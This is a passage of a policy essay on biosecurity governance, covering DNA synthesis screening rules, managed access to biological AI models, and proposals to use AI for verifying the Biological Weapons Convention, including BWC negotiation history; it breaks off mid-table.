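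Cost may keep small companies from screening DNA orders. In *Developing a common global baseline for nucleic acid synthesis screening*, Wheeler and colleagues (2024) write that the main barriers include the cost of building screening tools and the difficulty of fitting them into existing commercial practice and making them work across countries. They responded with the Common Mechanism, free software that any supplier can run. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Geneva non-profit that grew out of an NTI project, now maintains it. IBBIS also offers resources for checking customers and publishes a world map of suppliers and the policies that apply to them. Because the code is open, a government that distrusts American or European institutions can have its own engineers inspect it.

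The shared standard is ISO 20688-2, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2024. It deals mainly with the production and quality of synthetic genes, but it also includes requirements for screening sequences and customers. Companies follow it voluntarily, but a university can write it into a purchasing contract, and a parliament can cite it in a law, instead of drafting their own technical rules. A certificate mostly shows that a company has a procedure. Someone has to send realistic test orders to find out whether that procedure catches dangerous ones.

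### Which governments require screening

Earlier in 2026 *S3741 and the art of not dying*, a blog article from The Counterfactual, reported that no country had enacted a law requiring gene synthesis companies to screen. The United States has since come closest with NSTM-6, a policy the White House issued on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for the life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must use screening software that NIST has verified, check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will also test suppliers and their software with simulated attacks, so suppliers no longer certify themselves. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

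It also covers benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA inside a customer's own laboratory. New machines must block any job that verified software has not authorised. A university that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

The main gap is that privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals may still buy from anyone. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese report based on coverage in *Science*, quotes American specialists on other weaknesses. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the policy encourages manufacturers to take back older benchtop machines but does not require it. Drew Endy of Stanford welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubted that NIST would get enough money for so much work in so little time.

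Congress could close the main gap by passing a Senate bill from Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar. The bill would require screening by every supplier that sells to American customers, with audits and adversarial tests, according to AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. Leaders of American DNA manufacturers backed mandatory screening in the June 2026 open letter that the heads of the AI companies also signed, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The manufacturers have a commercial reason to support it, because firms that pay for screening currently compete with firms that don't.

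The European Union's proposed Biotech Act would require screening and reporting for certain high-risk products and benchtop machines, and create an advisory group to watch for new dangers, including those from AI models, according to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*. The European Commission cited differing or absent national rules as a reason to act. It presented the regulation on 16 December 2025, and health ministers held their first policy debate on it six months later, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive and opens discussions*. A committee of Austria's upper house was still debating the proposal on 7 October 2026. OTS's *EU-Ausschuss des Bundesrats* (2026) reports that every party there supported its general aims, but one member cited a warning from the Austrian provinces about giving more power to the Commission. The screening duties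 are a small part of the bill, which the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes mainly as a way to make European biotechnology more competitive, so disputes about other matters could delay them.

Britain relies on guidance from October 2024, which the UK government describes as voluntary. In August 2026 ministers were considering a law, according to unnamed sources in The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026). One option was to amend existing legislation to require laboratories to establish that their customers are legitimate. New Zealand has its own initiative.

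China has no compulsory national screening either, according to ChinaTalk, though parts of its Biosecurity Law could be read as calling for it. ChinaTalk estimates that the country has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers, so an agreement without China would leave a large gap.

American market-access rules might fill that gap faster than a formal treaty. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that such rules could spread screening through economic incentives, without multilateral diplomacy. A supplier in Shenzhen or Munich that wants to sell to American universities would have to meet the American conditions, and might then find it simpler to screen all its orders. But those conditions include reporting flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI. The Chinese government is unlikely to welcome Chinese companies reporting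 their customers to American law enforcement, and other governments may object too. Hopkins also recommends aligning American rules with ISO standards, which other countries help write, so that the rules would be easier to accept.

ChinaTalk proposes a different approach for Washington and Beijing, which it calls demonstrated cooperation. Each government would require screening for its own reasons and show the other evidence that it had done so. Screening makes a country safer even if its rival does not screen, because dangerous orders become harder to place with the country's own companies. In most arms control, by contrast, a country that keeps its promise while the other cheats ends up weaker. Screening is therefore one of the easier subjects on which rivals could cooperate, provided that companies in the stricter country don't lose much business.

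### What partial coverage is worth

Suppose 90% of the world's DNA companies screen orders, and a buyer with a dangerous order tries ten companies at random. The chance that all ten screen is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%, so the buyer has about a 65% chance of reaching at least one company that does not.

The calculation assumes that:

- the buyer cannot tell which companies screen, and is equally likely to pick any of them;
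- there are so many companies that each choice barely changes the odds for the next (with only 100 companies and no repeats, the 35% would fall to 33%);
- a company that screens always catches the order, and one that doesn't always ships it;
- a refusal has no consequences, so the buyer simply tries again.

None of these is quite true. Changing them one at a time shows which matter most.

| Assumption | Chance that at least one of ten orders gets through |
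|---|---|
| 90% of companies screen | 65% |
| 80% screen | 89% |
| 99% screen | 10% |
| 90% screen, but each screen misses one dangerous order in ten | 88% |
| 90% screen, and half of all refusals lead to the buyer being stopped | 18% |
| 90% screen, and every refusal leads to the buyer being stopped | 10% |

Raising coverage from 90% to 99% would help greatly, but the last few companies are probably the hardest to persuade. Acting on refusals achieves about as much with coverage still at 90%. If each refusal has an even chance of ending the search, the buyer has a 10% chance of succeeding on the first try, 4.5% on the second, about 2% on the third, and so on, for a total of about 18%.

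Reporting a refusal to other suppliers doesn't automatically have this effect. A company that never screens is unlikely to read a warning about a customer, and a careful company would probably have refused the order anyway. The warning helps when a screen might otherwise miss the order, when the law requires every supplier to check a shared list of refused customers, or when the police receive the report and investigate. Under the new American policy, reports go to the police. No comparable channel exists for reporting a buyer who is refused in Singapore and then tries Brazil. A neutral body such as IBBIS could run one, but a mistaken entry might cut an honest scientist off from suppliers everywhere, so each entry would need an expiry date and a quick way to appeal.

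It is uncertain how widely DNA orders are screened. ChinaTalk reports that firms with about 80% of global synthesis capacity screen voluntarily, but the share of companies that screen could be lower, because a few large firms could hold most of the capacity while dozens of small ones do no screening. A buyer who picks at random from a list of companies is as likely to pick a small firm as a large one. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026) sets out the funder Sentinel Bio's goal that more than 80% of companies screen by 2030, which suggests that fewer do so today.

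Monrad and colleagues also want policies to leave attackers unsure which suppliers might let an order through. Certification partly conflicts with this aim, because anyone can use a public list of approved suppliers to see which ones are missing. An unlisted company may still screen orders, so the list doesn't show exactly which ones have weak screening, but governments should avoid publishing more precise information, such as each company's test scores.

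The example covers only the purchase of the DNA. A buyer would still need laboratory skills that most of the novices in the 2025 trial lacked, so the chance of making a weapon is lower than the 65% chance of finding a careless supplier. This would be less of an obstacle for a trained scientist.

### Managed access to biological models

A DNA synthesis company can refuse an order because the customer has to request the DNA from it. The developer of a biological AI model can refuse a user only if it keeps the model on its own servers or chooses who may download it. Under managed access, the developer decides what each user can do with the model based on what it knows about them.

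A developer might divide users of a protein-design model into tiers like these:

1. Anyone can use a web version with the most hazardous functions switched off.
2. Researchers whose employer confirms their identity can use most functions, and the developer keeps records of their requests.
3. A few researchers with an approved project can use the full model in a secure computing environment, from which they cannot copy the weights.

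A developer that limits access to a model asks much the same questions about a user as a DNA company asks about a customer. A shared system for verifying scientists could therefore serve both, so that laboratories would not have to prove their identity again to every supplier.

NTI has recommended managed access for biological design tools since 2024, and the AIxBio Global Forum has a working group on such tools. Chan and colleagues list access limits among the safeguards developers have already tried, along with screening user requests and model outputs, making a model "unlearn" hazardous material, and locking its weights against retraining. Developers of general models have adopted similar access limits. When Anthropic introduced its strictest biology filters in May 2025, it allowed exemptions for vetted scientific customers.

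Google DeepMind limited access to AlphaFold 3, partly for commercial reasons. In May 2024 it offered the model only through a website with daily limits. Many scientists protested that they could not check or build on the work. Six months later the company released the code, but gave the weights only to academic researchers who applied for them. A developer can therefore start with strict rules and loosen them as it learns more about the risks and the demand, but it can't tighten them again once people have the weights.

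### Where the figure of under 3% comes from

Few biological AI models have any safeguard. NTI puts the share at "<3%" on an undated web page that cites no source. The closest match is a database kept by Epoch AI, which tracks AI models. According to Shaping Tomorrow's *The Homology Trap* (2026), the database held 1,196 biological models on 20 February 2026, of which about 38 (3.2%) had a documented safeguard. Excluding language models, the share was 1.4%. A documented risk assessment was also rare, at 2.5%. An Epoch survey published in January 2025 found safeguards on 3% of about 370 models.

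"About 3%" is well founded, but "under 3%" is right only for some versions of the count. The counting method matters more than the exact figure. Epoch counted safeguards that developers had documented, so it would miss any precaution that nobody wrote down. The total also includes many models that may need no safeguard, such as one that predicts how a harmless enzyme folds. A low percentage could therefore mean that developers have left nearly all the dangerous models unprotected, or that most of the models are not dangerous.

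Chan and colleagues cite a survey of 57 leading tools that found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how easily people can get it. If developers were reserving their precautions for hazardous tools, those tools should have been harder to get. The sample was small, but the result suggests that the low figure at least partly reflects neglect. The gap can also spread, because a developer who adapts an unprotected model starts without safeguards, and roughly one in five models in Epoch's database is an adapted version of an existing model.

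### The objections to restricted access

Scientists who favour open models argue that outsiders need to run a model to check its developer's claims, including those about safety. They also argue that closed models give a few companies power over which research goes ahead, and that restricting a model achieves little if a similar one is free to download, because attackers will use that one and only honest researchers will apply for access to the restricted model.

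Researchers in poorer countries have further reasons for concern. A reviewer in California may recognise Oxford's name but not a good laboratory in Kampala. Applicants may lack a long publication record, a company credit card or an internet connection fast enough to use a model on distant servers. Some live in countries under sanctions. Restricted access also revives the old dispute over export controls and the BWC's Article X. Approving applicants simply because they work at famous institutions would also be poor security, because insiders there have the skills an attacker needs.

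Supporters of managed access can answer part of this by restricting only the few models that tests show to be hazardous. Because a model's availability today is unrelated to its danger, testing might even lead companies to release some harmless models they now keep closed. Regional bodies could vet applicants. An African academy of sciences, for example, could vouch for the laboratory in Kampala. A developer could promise a decision within two weeks, give reasons for each refusal and let the applicant appeal to someone outside the company. Outside reviewers could check safety claims in the secure environment without removing the weights from it.

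These answers are good, but they depend on agreement about which abilities are hazardous, and Chan and colleagues say that developers and policymakers have not drawn clear and consistent boundaries. People can also turn to free alternatives, so managed access can delay the spread of a new ability only until someone publishes an open model that matches it. Perhaps that takes a year, which would be long enough to update screening software or prepare a vaccine if somebody uses the time to do so. The case for tiered access is therefore strongest when tests show that a new model is well ahead of anything already public, and weak when a model has many open equivalents.

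### What adoption needs, and who pays

Two workshops in 2026 tried to turn ideas of this kind into plans. RAND and Helena, an organisation that develops projects on global problems, held the first in January to identify measures against AI-enabled biological threats. For the second, on 7 May, they brought 15 specialists in biosecurity, health, AI, national security and foreign policy to Washington to plan how to carry out the measures. For each one, the participants had to identify the desired outcomes, a way to gauge success, the resources and people required, the prerequisites and the likely obstacles.

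By that test, synthesis screening is much closer to ready than managed access. It has working software, an international standard, suppliers who support regulation and proposed measures of success. Sentinel Bio, for example, wants 90% of suppliers to correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests by 2030, with honest customers still able to get DNA cheaply and without much trouble. Even so, Monrad and colleagues could not find anyone working full-time on securing benchtop machines. Managed access has no agreed measure of success, and no body comparable to NIST has the job of testing it.

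Both also need money. A study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, estimated that each £1 spent on screening in Britain yields roughly £3.50 in benefits. Americans for Responsible Innovation expects a broadly similar return in the United States (*Competitive Compliance*, 2026). Such estimates depend heavily on guesses about how likely an attack is and how much screening would reduce that likelihood. The ratio also doesn't show who pays and who benefits. Suppliers pay for screening, but the benefits go to everyone spared from illness, many of them in other countries, so a small supplier in a poor country has little reason to pay for it.

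Philanthropy has so far covered much of the cost of the common tools. Open Philanthropy, Effective Giving and the Peterson Foundation, for example, supported Wheeler and colleagues' work on the Common Mechanism. Suppliers that use free software still have to pay people to review flagged orders and check customers. The Hindustan Times article argues that safeguards need a permanent maintenance budget, and suggests that India could maintain them as an affordable service for laboratories at home and across the Global South. Some suppliers may prefer an Indian service to American screening firms because their customers' orders are commercially sensitive.

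Governments already have a channel for helping other countries with such costs. The G7 countries and Russia founded the Global Partnership Against the Spread of Weapons and Materials of Mass Destruction in 2002, at first mainly to secure what remained of the Soviet arsenals. Russia is no longer a member, and the partnership now includes about thirty countries and the European Union. Its work includes biological security in Africa and elsewhere. The partnership has no central fund. Its members meet to compare needs and offers, and each pays for the projects it chooses.

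That arrangement suits one-time purchases, such as equipment for a secure laboratory, better than screening, which costs money every year. If a donor pays to install the software and train two reviewers, three years later the software may be out of date and the reviewers may have left. A better grant would cover salaries and updates for several years, and help the country's regulator write a short rule based on the ISO standard. Members could also pay for regional reviewers who serve several small suppliers, since a company that gets one suspicious order a month doesn't need a full-time specialist.

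## Whether AI can help check that states keep the ban

DNA screening and limits on access to models mainly stop private buyers. A government that wanted a biological weapon could buy its own synthesis machines, train its own models and exempt its own laboratories from the rules. Because the BWC has no inspectors, other governments would have to rely largely on their intelligence services to detect this. In September 2025 the American president proposed using AI to check whether states comply with the convention.

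### What counts as verification

Verification means gathering and judging evidence about whether a state keeps its treaty obligations, under agreed rules. States agree in advance what each must declare, which sites outsiders may visit and who decides what the findings mean. A satellite photograph held by one government may be good evidence, but it is not verification, because no other state has agreed how to weigh it.

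The Chemical Weapons Convention has such rules and inspectors to apply them, but its members still have to keep the system current. In October 2026 Britain called on them to update it in light of new technology, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*.

The BWC's nearest equivalent to a compliance check is the yearly reports known as confidence-building measures, in which a state might list its vaccine plants and high-containment laboratories. Nobody checks the entries. Smith and colleagues report that 60 of the 189 states parties submitted a report every year from 2020, 76 in some years and 53 in none. By mid-2025, 35 had not submitted one since the system began in 1987. The usual reasons are too few staff and too much paperwork, so a missing report is weak evidence that a state is hiding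 something.

A state can also practise voluntary transparency by inviting foreign experts to visit, as Georgia did in 2018 at a laboratory that Russia had accused of weapons work. Because the host chooses the site, the date and the guests, a visit may reassure a neutral country but will rarely convince an accuser.

An investigation of alleged use begins after people, animals or crops have fallen ill. The UN Secretary-General can send experts to establish whether someone used a biological or chemical weapon. Britain also supports a proposed network of laboratories, under the chemical weapons treaty, that would identify toxins from living things after an attack. Neither measure can expose a secret programme that has not yet used a weapon.

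### Why biology is hard to check

Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and compare the result with a plant's accounts. This method doesn't suit bacteria, because they multiply. A state doesn't need to keep a large stock, and a small sample that would be lawful in a hospital could start a production run. The same tanks can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon, so the equipment doesn't reveal its purpose either. Laboratories also routinely sterilise their equipment, so inspectors who arrive after weeks of argument about access may find a clean building and have no way to tell why someone cleaned it.

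Companies have their own reasons to keep inspectors out. A drug maker's most valuable secrets may be its microbial strains and the conditions in which it grows them, and inspectors would want to see both. In 1994, under an arrangement among Russia, Britain and the United States, Russian officials visited the drug company Pfizer's American plants. The visits settled little and left American industry wary of any wider inspection system.

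The Soviet Union joined the BWC and then expanded a secret biological weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned its true extent largely from defectors, beginning in 1989.

Iraq is the best evidence that checking can work. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors compared Iraq's imports of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria, with what its hospitals could use, and found that Iraq had bought tens of tonnes too much. In July 1995 Iraq admitted producing biological agents, and in August, after a senior official defected, it admitted putting them into weapons. The decisive comparison was simple enough for software to make quickly. But the inspectors also had exceptional powers, which the Security Council had imposed on a defeated country, and they could keep returning to ask where the surplus medium had gone.

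### The protocol that failed in 2001

BWC members tried for years to agree on a milder system that would apply to everyone. Government experts studied possible measures in 1992 and 1993. A negotiating body called the Ad Hoc Group then began work on a protocol, an additional treaty that would bind the states that joined it.

A draft by the BWC Ad Hoc Group (1997) shows how slowly the negotiations went. One sentence proposed that each state send an initial declaration to a future organisation within 60 days of the protocol taking effect. Diplomats put square brackets around words they have not agreed on, and in that sentence the brackets enclosed the organisation, the number 60 and the word "verification".

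By the spring of 2001 the group's chair, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had produced a compromise text. Under it, states would have declared their most relevant facilities, such as those working on biological defence, and received occasional visits from a small international staff. A state that suspected another of a violation could have asked for an investigation.

In July the United States rejected the text and said that no redrafting could make it acceptable. American officials argued that the protocol would not catch a determined cheat, and that its visits would put defensive research and company secrets at risk. They also feared that it would weaken export controls. Other governments also had objections, so the protocol might have failed anyway, but without the United States the talks stopped. At the Review Conference that December, the United States proposed ending the group's mandate, and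 the meeting was suspended for a year.

The American complaints that the system was too weak and too intrusive can both be right. Visits that reveal more about cheats also reveal more about honest companies, so fixing either fault tends to make the other worse. Much of AI's appeal is that it seems able to find more violations without more visits.

### Russia's complaints in 2022

Without a protocol, a state that suspects a violation has only the treaty's own procedures. Russia used them in 2022, after it invaded Ukraine, to pursue its allegations about American-funded laboratories there. It requested a formal consultative meeting under Article V, and the meeting took place in Geneva that September (CBW Events, 2022). Russia presented documents, and the United States and Ukraine replied that the laboratories did ordinary public health work. The meeting ended without agreement on whether they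 had answered Russia's questions.

Russia then made the first complaint to the Security Council under Article VI and proposed a commission of Council members to investigate. On 2 November 2022 only Russia and China voted for it. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. The proposal needed nine votes, and even with nine, a permanent member could have vetoed it.

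Most governments found the allegations unconvincing, but the procedure would have handled a well-founded complaint no better. No neutral body had visited the laboratories or tested the documents, so delegates had to judge evidence that the two sides had selected. The procedure could not clear an innocent state, and it would have posed little risk to a guilty one that had a veto or an ally with one.

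### The American proposal

On 23 September 2025, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC. Its main tool would be "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025), in a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, called the declaration unexpected. The United States had resisted talks on verification for more than two decades.

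The passage took less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech, according to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), by an arms control specialist who has attended BWC meetings for 29 years. Trump linked the plan to risky research, which he blamed for the COVID-19 pandemic, but didn't explain what the system would examine or who would run it. No fact sheet or briefing paper accompanied the speech.

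American officials gave their fullest explanation in Geneva on 15 December 2025, at a lunchtime event outside the formal meeting. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, said that AI could strengthen the treaty's implementation and "possibly support eventual verification measures". His examples were:

- helping states to fill in their yearly reports, and improving the reports;
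- flagging research that might cause concern;
- watching supply chains, detecting attacks early and tracing who was responsible;
- improving the screening of DNA orders.

These tasks are useful, but most would help a government police its own territory or respond to an attack, not tell it whether another state was cheating. DiNanno turned to verification in his last paragraph, where he called for "new thinking" and didn't mention AI. When someone from a non-governmental organisation asked how the officials would prepare an AI system for verification and show that it worked, the speakers avoided the question.

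The Trench found no background documents from the event and no American working paper for that month's BWC meetings. So as of January 2026, other governments had no published design, budget or list of partners to assess. When the Working Group's August session opened, the United States had still not submitted a paper to it.

The wider American position on AI also makes a shared system look less likely. At a Security Council meeting on 23 September 2026, a year after Trump's speech, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons and for stronger verification. White House adviser Michael Kratsios opposed a global regulatory body and urged governments to build their own expertise and share good practice, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). A verification system could exist without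 a global AI regulator, but an international body would have to run it.

### What software could do with declarations and records

Smith and colleagues, writing for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) in March 2026, looked at narrower tasks for AI. They found no case of AI being used for BWC reporting, though tax, customs and financial authorities already use it for similar work.

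The most practical use of AI is to make the yearly reports comparable. States send them as scanned pages, electronic forms and free text. A language model could collect each facility's type, activities and governing laws in one table. It could then flag a laboratory that appears in last year's report but not this year's, or a cited law that the country has since replaced. Smith and colleagues are mainly thinking of a government checking its own report before sending it. The government would need a secure system connected to its ministries' files, consistent formats, and an official who reads the draft and takes responsibility for it. Other states comparing finished reports would also need permission to use those that are not public, and an agreed way to ask about discrepancies.

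Software could also search open sources, such as scientific papers, satellite images and public genetic databases, for activity that doesn't fit a country's declarations. For example, if an institute missing from the declarations published a cluster of papers on one dangerous organism, that would be worth asking about. This is much more demanding than the first job because public data are patchy, a country that publishes a lot would attract more attention than a secretive one, and peaceful and hostile research often look alike. States would have to agree on which sources count, how to test the model and how an accused government could contest its output. Smith and colleagues note that the BWC has no body to do any of this, and they regard AI verification as largely an idea so far. Nuclear inspectors have an easier start because the machine learning they are exploring can analyse video from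 cameras that states have already allowed them to install.

Laboratories produce more digital records than inspectors can read, including door logs, equipment readings and inventories. Drug manufacturers already use AI to spot unusual patterns in such data. A national regulator could do the same between visits, which would have helped during the pandemic, when many inspections stopped. This would require well-organised records and inspectors who know the site. It could help a government meet its duty to prevent private misuse, but a government with a secret weapons programme would be very unlikely to submit that programme's records.

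#### Keeping records trustworthy

Another proposal would help detect tampering with states' reports. A computer can turn any document into a short code called a hash, and changing even one letter of the document produces a different code. States could keep their reports and store only the hashes, with the time of each entry, in a distributed ledger, a shared record that nobody can alter unnoticed. If a government later produced its 2027 report, anyone with access to the ledger could confirm that the text matched the one registered in 2027.

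The ledger needs an operator that every participant accepts, rules on who may write to it and read it, and protection for the descriptive data, since even a file's title and date can reveal sensitive information. It also needs enough users. Smith and colleagues recall that a shipping ledger built by Maersk and IBM failed partly because too few others in the industry supported it. A ledger also cannot correct a false report. If a state leaves out a laboratory in 2027, the ledger will preserve the omission, which could still be useful evidence if the laboratory comes to light.

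### What a system that is right 95% of the time would find

Suppose the world has 10,000 relevant facilities, and five of them do prohibited work. An AI system examines them all and is right 95% of the time, both about violators and about innocent facilities. These figures are invented, and the accuracy is generous. On average, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
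| Violators | 4.75 | 0.25 | 5 |
| Innocent facilities | 499.75 | 9,495.25 | 9,995 |
| All facilities | 504.5 | 9,495.5 | 10,000 |

The system flags about five violators and 500 innocent facilities, so only about one flag in 100 is correct. Most flags are wrong even though the system is accurate, because innocent facilities outnumber violators by about 2,000 to one and the system wrongly flags 5% of them. For half the flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about one innocent facility in 2,100.

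The list would still be valuable to inspectors. It probably contains all five violators, whereas 505 facilities picked at random would have less than a one-in-four chance of including any. But someone would have to visit the flagged facilities or find another way to sort them. The chemical weapons inspectors made about 240 visits to industrial sites a year before the pandemic, so an organisation of that size would need about two years to visit every facility on the list.

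Cheaper checks could shorten the list of flagged facilities. If each facility had to answer written questions, and the people judging the answers were also right 95% of the time, about 30 facilities would remain, including four or five violators. Another equally accurate check, such as a visit, would leave five or six, about three-quarters of them violators. This works only if the checks produce different errors. If the reviewers rely on the same misleading documents as the software, they will probably repeat its error.

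Without an agreed way to follow up on them, the flags could do harm. A country with 1,000 facilities would have about 50 of them wrongly flagged, and a rival could present these at the UN as the findings of a neutral machine. There is also a 23% chance that the system misses at least one of the five violators, and that violator's government could then cite the clean result as proof of innocence.

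The system's real accuracy would also be hard to measure. Historians know of only a few large state programmes, most of them decades old, so a developer would have almost no confirmed violators to train or test the system on. A future violator could also study what the system looks for and try to avoid it.

### The argument over an AI system

Supporters have a good case even if AI would miss some violations. More records already exist than any international staff could read. Many smaller countries have no intelligence service able to follow foreign biology, and a shared system would give them better evidence than a powerful ally's word. Analysing public information doesn't expose companies' production methods, a risk the United States complained about in 2001. The proposal also has political value if it brings the United States back to discussing verification, which it had avoided for most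 of this century.

Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that AI can build trust by improving how members collect, compare and interpret information, but cannot create a verification regime they have not agreed to.

One objection is that states would distrust a model controlled by a rival. If an American company trains the model and an American agency chooses the data, Russia, China and Iran will assume that it finds violations where Washington wants to find them, and the United States would think the same of a Chinese system. Publishing the code would help a little, but nobody can tell whether a large model is fair by reading its weights. It would be better for several countries to run their own models on the same agreed data and compare the results. Either government would find it difficult to dismiss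 a facility that both the American and the Chinese systems flagged. Where the systems disagreed, specialists could examine why. States would not all have to trust one model, but they would still have to agree on the data.

Public data can also be manipulated. A hostile government could plant false papers, purchase notices or social media posts to make a rival look guilty, and language models have made convincing fakes easy to produce. The Trench's *Evidence Poisoning* names this threat to open-source research. A violator could use the same methods to hide real signs of its programme among harmless-looking material. The designers could require every flag to rest on sources with separate origins, and give more weight to records whose time and author a ledger can confirm. These precautions would stop crude forgeries, but a patient intelligence service might still get round them, so a flag should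 prompt questions before anyone makes an accusation.

The lack of agreed follow-up is the most serious objection, because better software can't remove it. Smith and colleagues warn that, without shared standards, AI could amplify disagreement between states. Supporters could reply that Article V already lets any state ask another for an explanation, so members could begin with written questions and a deadline for answers while they negotiate about visits. That would be worth trying, but states met under Article V in 2022 and left with the same opinions. If an AI system had flagged the Ukrainian laboratories, Russia would have cited the result as further support for its claims, and if the system had cleared them, Russia would have rejected it. Either way, there was no team that both sides had agreed in advance to admit and believe.

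AI can already help with reports and is worth testing on open sources, but it can't replace the verification agreement that states failed to reach in 2001. It might make such an agreement somewhat easier to reach, because narrowing 10,000 facilities to a short list would mean fewer visits and expose fewer trade secrets.

### What the 2026 draft says about verification

Negotiations on the bargain itself have slowly resumed. At the close of the Working Group's August 2026 session, Ambassador Leonardo Bencini of Italy, who had presided over the 2022 Review Conference, said that the conference had broken a 21-year deadlock and put verification back on the agenda, according to the United Nations transcript. The group's draft report would have the 2027 Review Conference set up another body, open to all states parties, to discuss compliance and verification. The group is not designing a verification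 system itself. CBW Events reports that by February 2026 there was clear consensus that such a body should exist, and that the dispute was about its instructions.

According to The Trench, the December 2025 draft would have the new body develop concrete measures, "including possible legally binding measures", to build confidence in compliance and to detect and deter violations. The body would also consider methods and techniques for verification, which could include AI systems.

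The phrase about legally binding measures comes from the Working Group's 2022 mandate, which included the word "possible" to avoid deciding the matter early. In February 2026 some delegations repeated the 2022 argument that no effective verification system has ever been voluntary. Others answered that a system with a binding core could also have voluntary parts, so the new body should be free to study both. Bastiaan Blaauw of the Netherlands consulted the delegations and concluded that the chair's original wording was still the best basis. In August the United States again raised questions about "legally-binding", according to CBW Events.

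A state that has made only a political commitment to answer questions about a flagged laboratory can stop answering when the questions become awkward. A binding rule would make the refusal itself a breach, but only for states that had joined the new agreement, and the state under most suspicion might not join.

Delegations also disagreed about which obligations to check. In February the United States proposed concentrating on Article I, which contains the ban, and Article II, which requires states to destroy or convert to peaceful use any weapons they had when they joined. Many delegations wanted a wider scope. Some pointed out that other articles also contain prohibitions, such as Article III's on transfers, and some wanted to verify whether rich countries share peaceful technology under Article X. The narrow scope would leave out Article IV, which requires governments to prevent misuse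 by people and companies on their territory. The new body could then check whether a state was using an AI model to design a weapon, but not whether it supervised the companies that sell such models.

In August, India asked for the text to say that any arrangement should apply in an "equal and non-discriminatory manner for all states parties". On the last day, 21 August, the Dutch facilitator offered a compromise that used language from Article I to describe what the discussions might cover. Delegations provisionally agreed to almost all of the remaining sub-paragraphs.

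The new body would be short of time even with a good mandate. The Netherlands said in *BTWC Working Group*, an undated statement on an earlier draft, that negotiators in the 1990s had almost as many weeks a year for verification as the present group has hours. That draft gave the new body 20 days of meetings, which the Dutch called moderate by past standards but perhaps a lot in present circumstances. They also warned that the draft's phrase "credible evidence of compliance and non-compliance" assumed a very ambitious form of verification and so could prejudge the new body's decisions.

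The Working Group holds its last session from 7 to 11 December 2026. If the group adopts the report and the Review Conference accepts it, the new body could start work after the conference in 2027. Before then, a government with an AI tool could run it on old public reports, publish the false alarms along with the successes, and let other countries' scientists repeat the test.

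## Why agreement by consensus has been hard

The proposed verification body, the panel of scientific advisers and a new fund for cooperation are all in one draft report. Any BWC state party can block that report, because the BWC Working Group's December 2022 mandate requires the group to work and to adopt its final report by consensus. The governments holding up the report have argued about trade, money and procedure, and hardly at all about AI. But the BWC's members can't set up a body to study AI until they settle these arguments or work around them.

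To adopt a text by consensus, the chair reads it out, asks for objections and, if nobody speaks, declares it adopted. States don't have to say yes, and most stay silent about something they dislike. Ambassador Meyer, who chairs the group, often describes consensus as a solution that nobody likes but everyone can live with. If a delegate objects, the chair can ask for new wording, ask the objector and its opponents to work it out together, or move on to another paragraph.

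Even rare objections can easily block consensus in a body this large. If each of the 189 states parties independently had a 99% chance of accepting a report, the chance of all of them accepting it would be about 15%. The real odds are better, because governments bargain with one another and a lone objector loses goodwill. Still, the consensus rule gives the most power to the government that cares least whether the report passes, since it can hold out for more than a government that badly wants a result.

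The consensus rule also uses up time. The 2011 Review Conference encouraged states to report on their cooperation "at least biannually", which can mean twice a year or every two years. The United Nations transcript shows that delegates spent much of the morning of 18 August 2026 on that word. The treaty's support unit explained that the conference had meant every two years. Nobody acted in bad faith or disagreed about how often to report, but India wanted to quote the old decision exactly, and Britain feared that the record would then show states cutting their reporting from twice a year to once every two years. The delegates eventually found wording that avoided the problem.

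States keep the consensus rule because they don't want others to outvote them on matters of national security. The Review Conferences' rules of procedure allow a vote as a last resort, but members have always avoided one. Even if a majority voted to create a verification body against the wishes of Russia or the United States, it couldn't make either country cooperate with that body.

### From the 2022 mandate to August 2026

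The 2022 conference gave the group seven topics: cooperation in peaceful biology, scientific developments, confidence-building, compliance and verification, national laws, help for states under attack, and the treaty's organisation and finances. It also asked for recommendations on setting up the science mechanism and a second mechanism for cooperation and assistance. The conference allotted the group 15 days a year for substantive talks from 2023 to 2026 and urged it to finish before the end of 2025 if possible.

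The early sessions dealt mostly with ideas. CBW Events' *Chair's proposal introduced in plenary and discussion of the ICA mechanism* (2024) reports that the chair introduced his own proposal in December 2024, and that the public meeting on the cooperation mechanism that afternoon stopped after some further statements, with no reason given. The BWC Meeting of States Parties (2024) then scheduled three more weeks of talks for 2025.

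Delegates ran out of time at the seventh session. When it closed on 12 December 2025, they had just reached the top of page 21 of a 29-page draft. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) describes much of the session as "frustratingly repetitive" and singles out Iran for repeatedly proposing changes that no other delegation had supported in earlier talks. The chair announced an extra session for February 2026, which used a week that states had planned for August.

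Agreement then came faster, as the official counts show.

| Date | Share of the draft agreed | What the figure counts |
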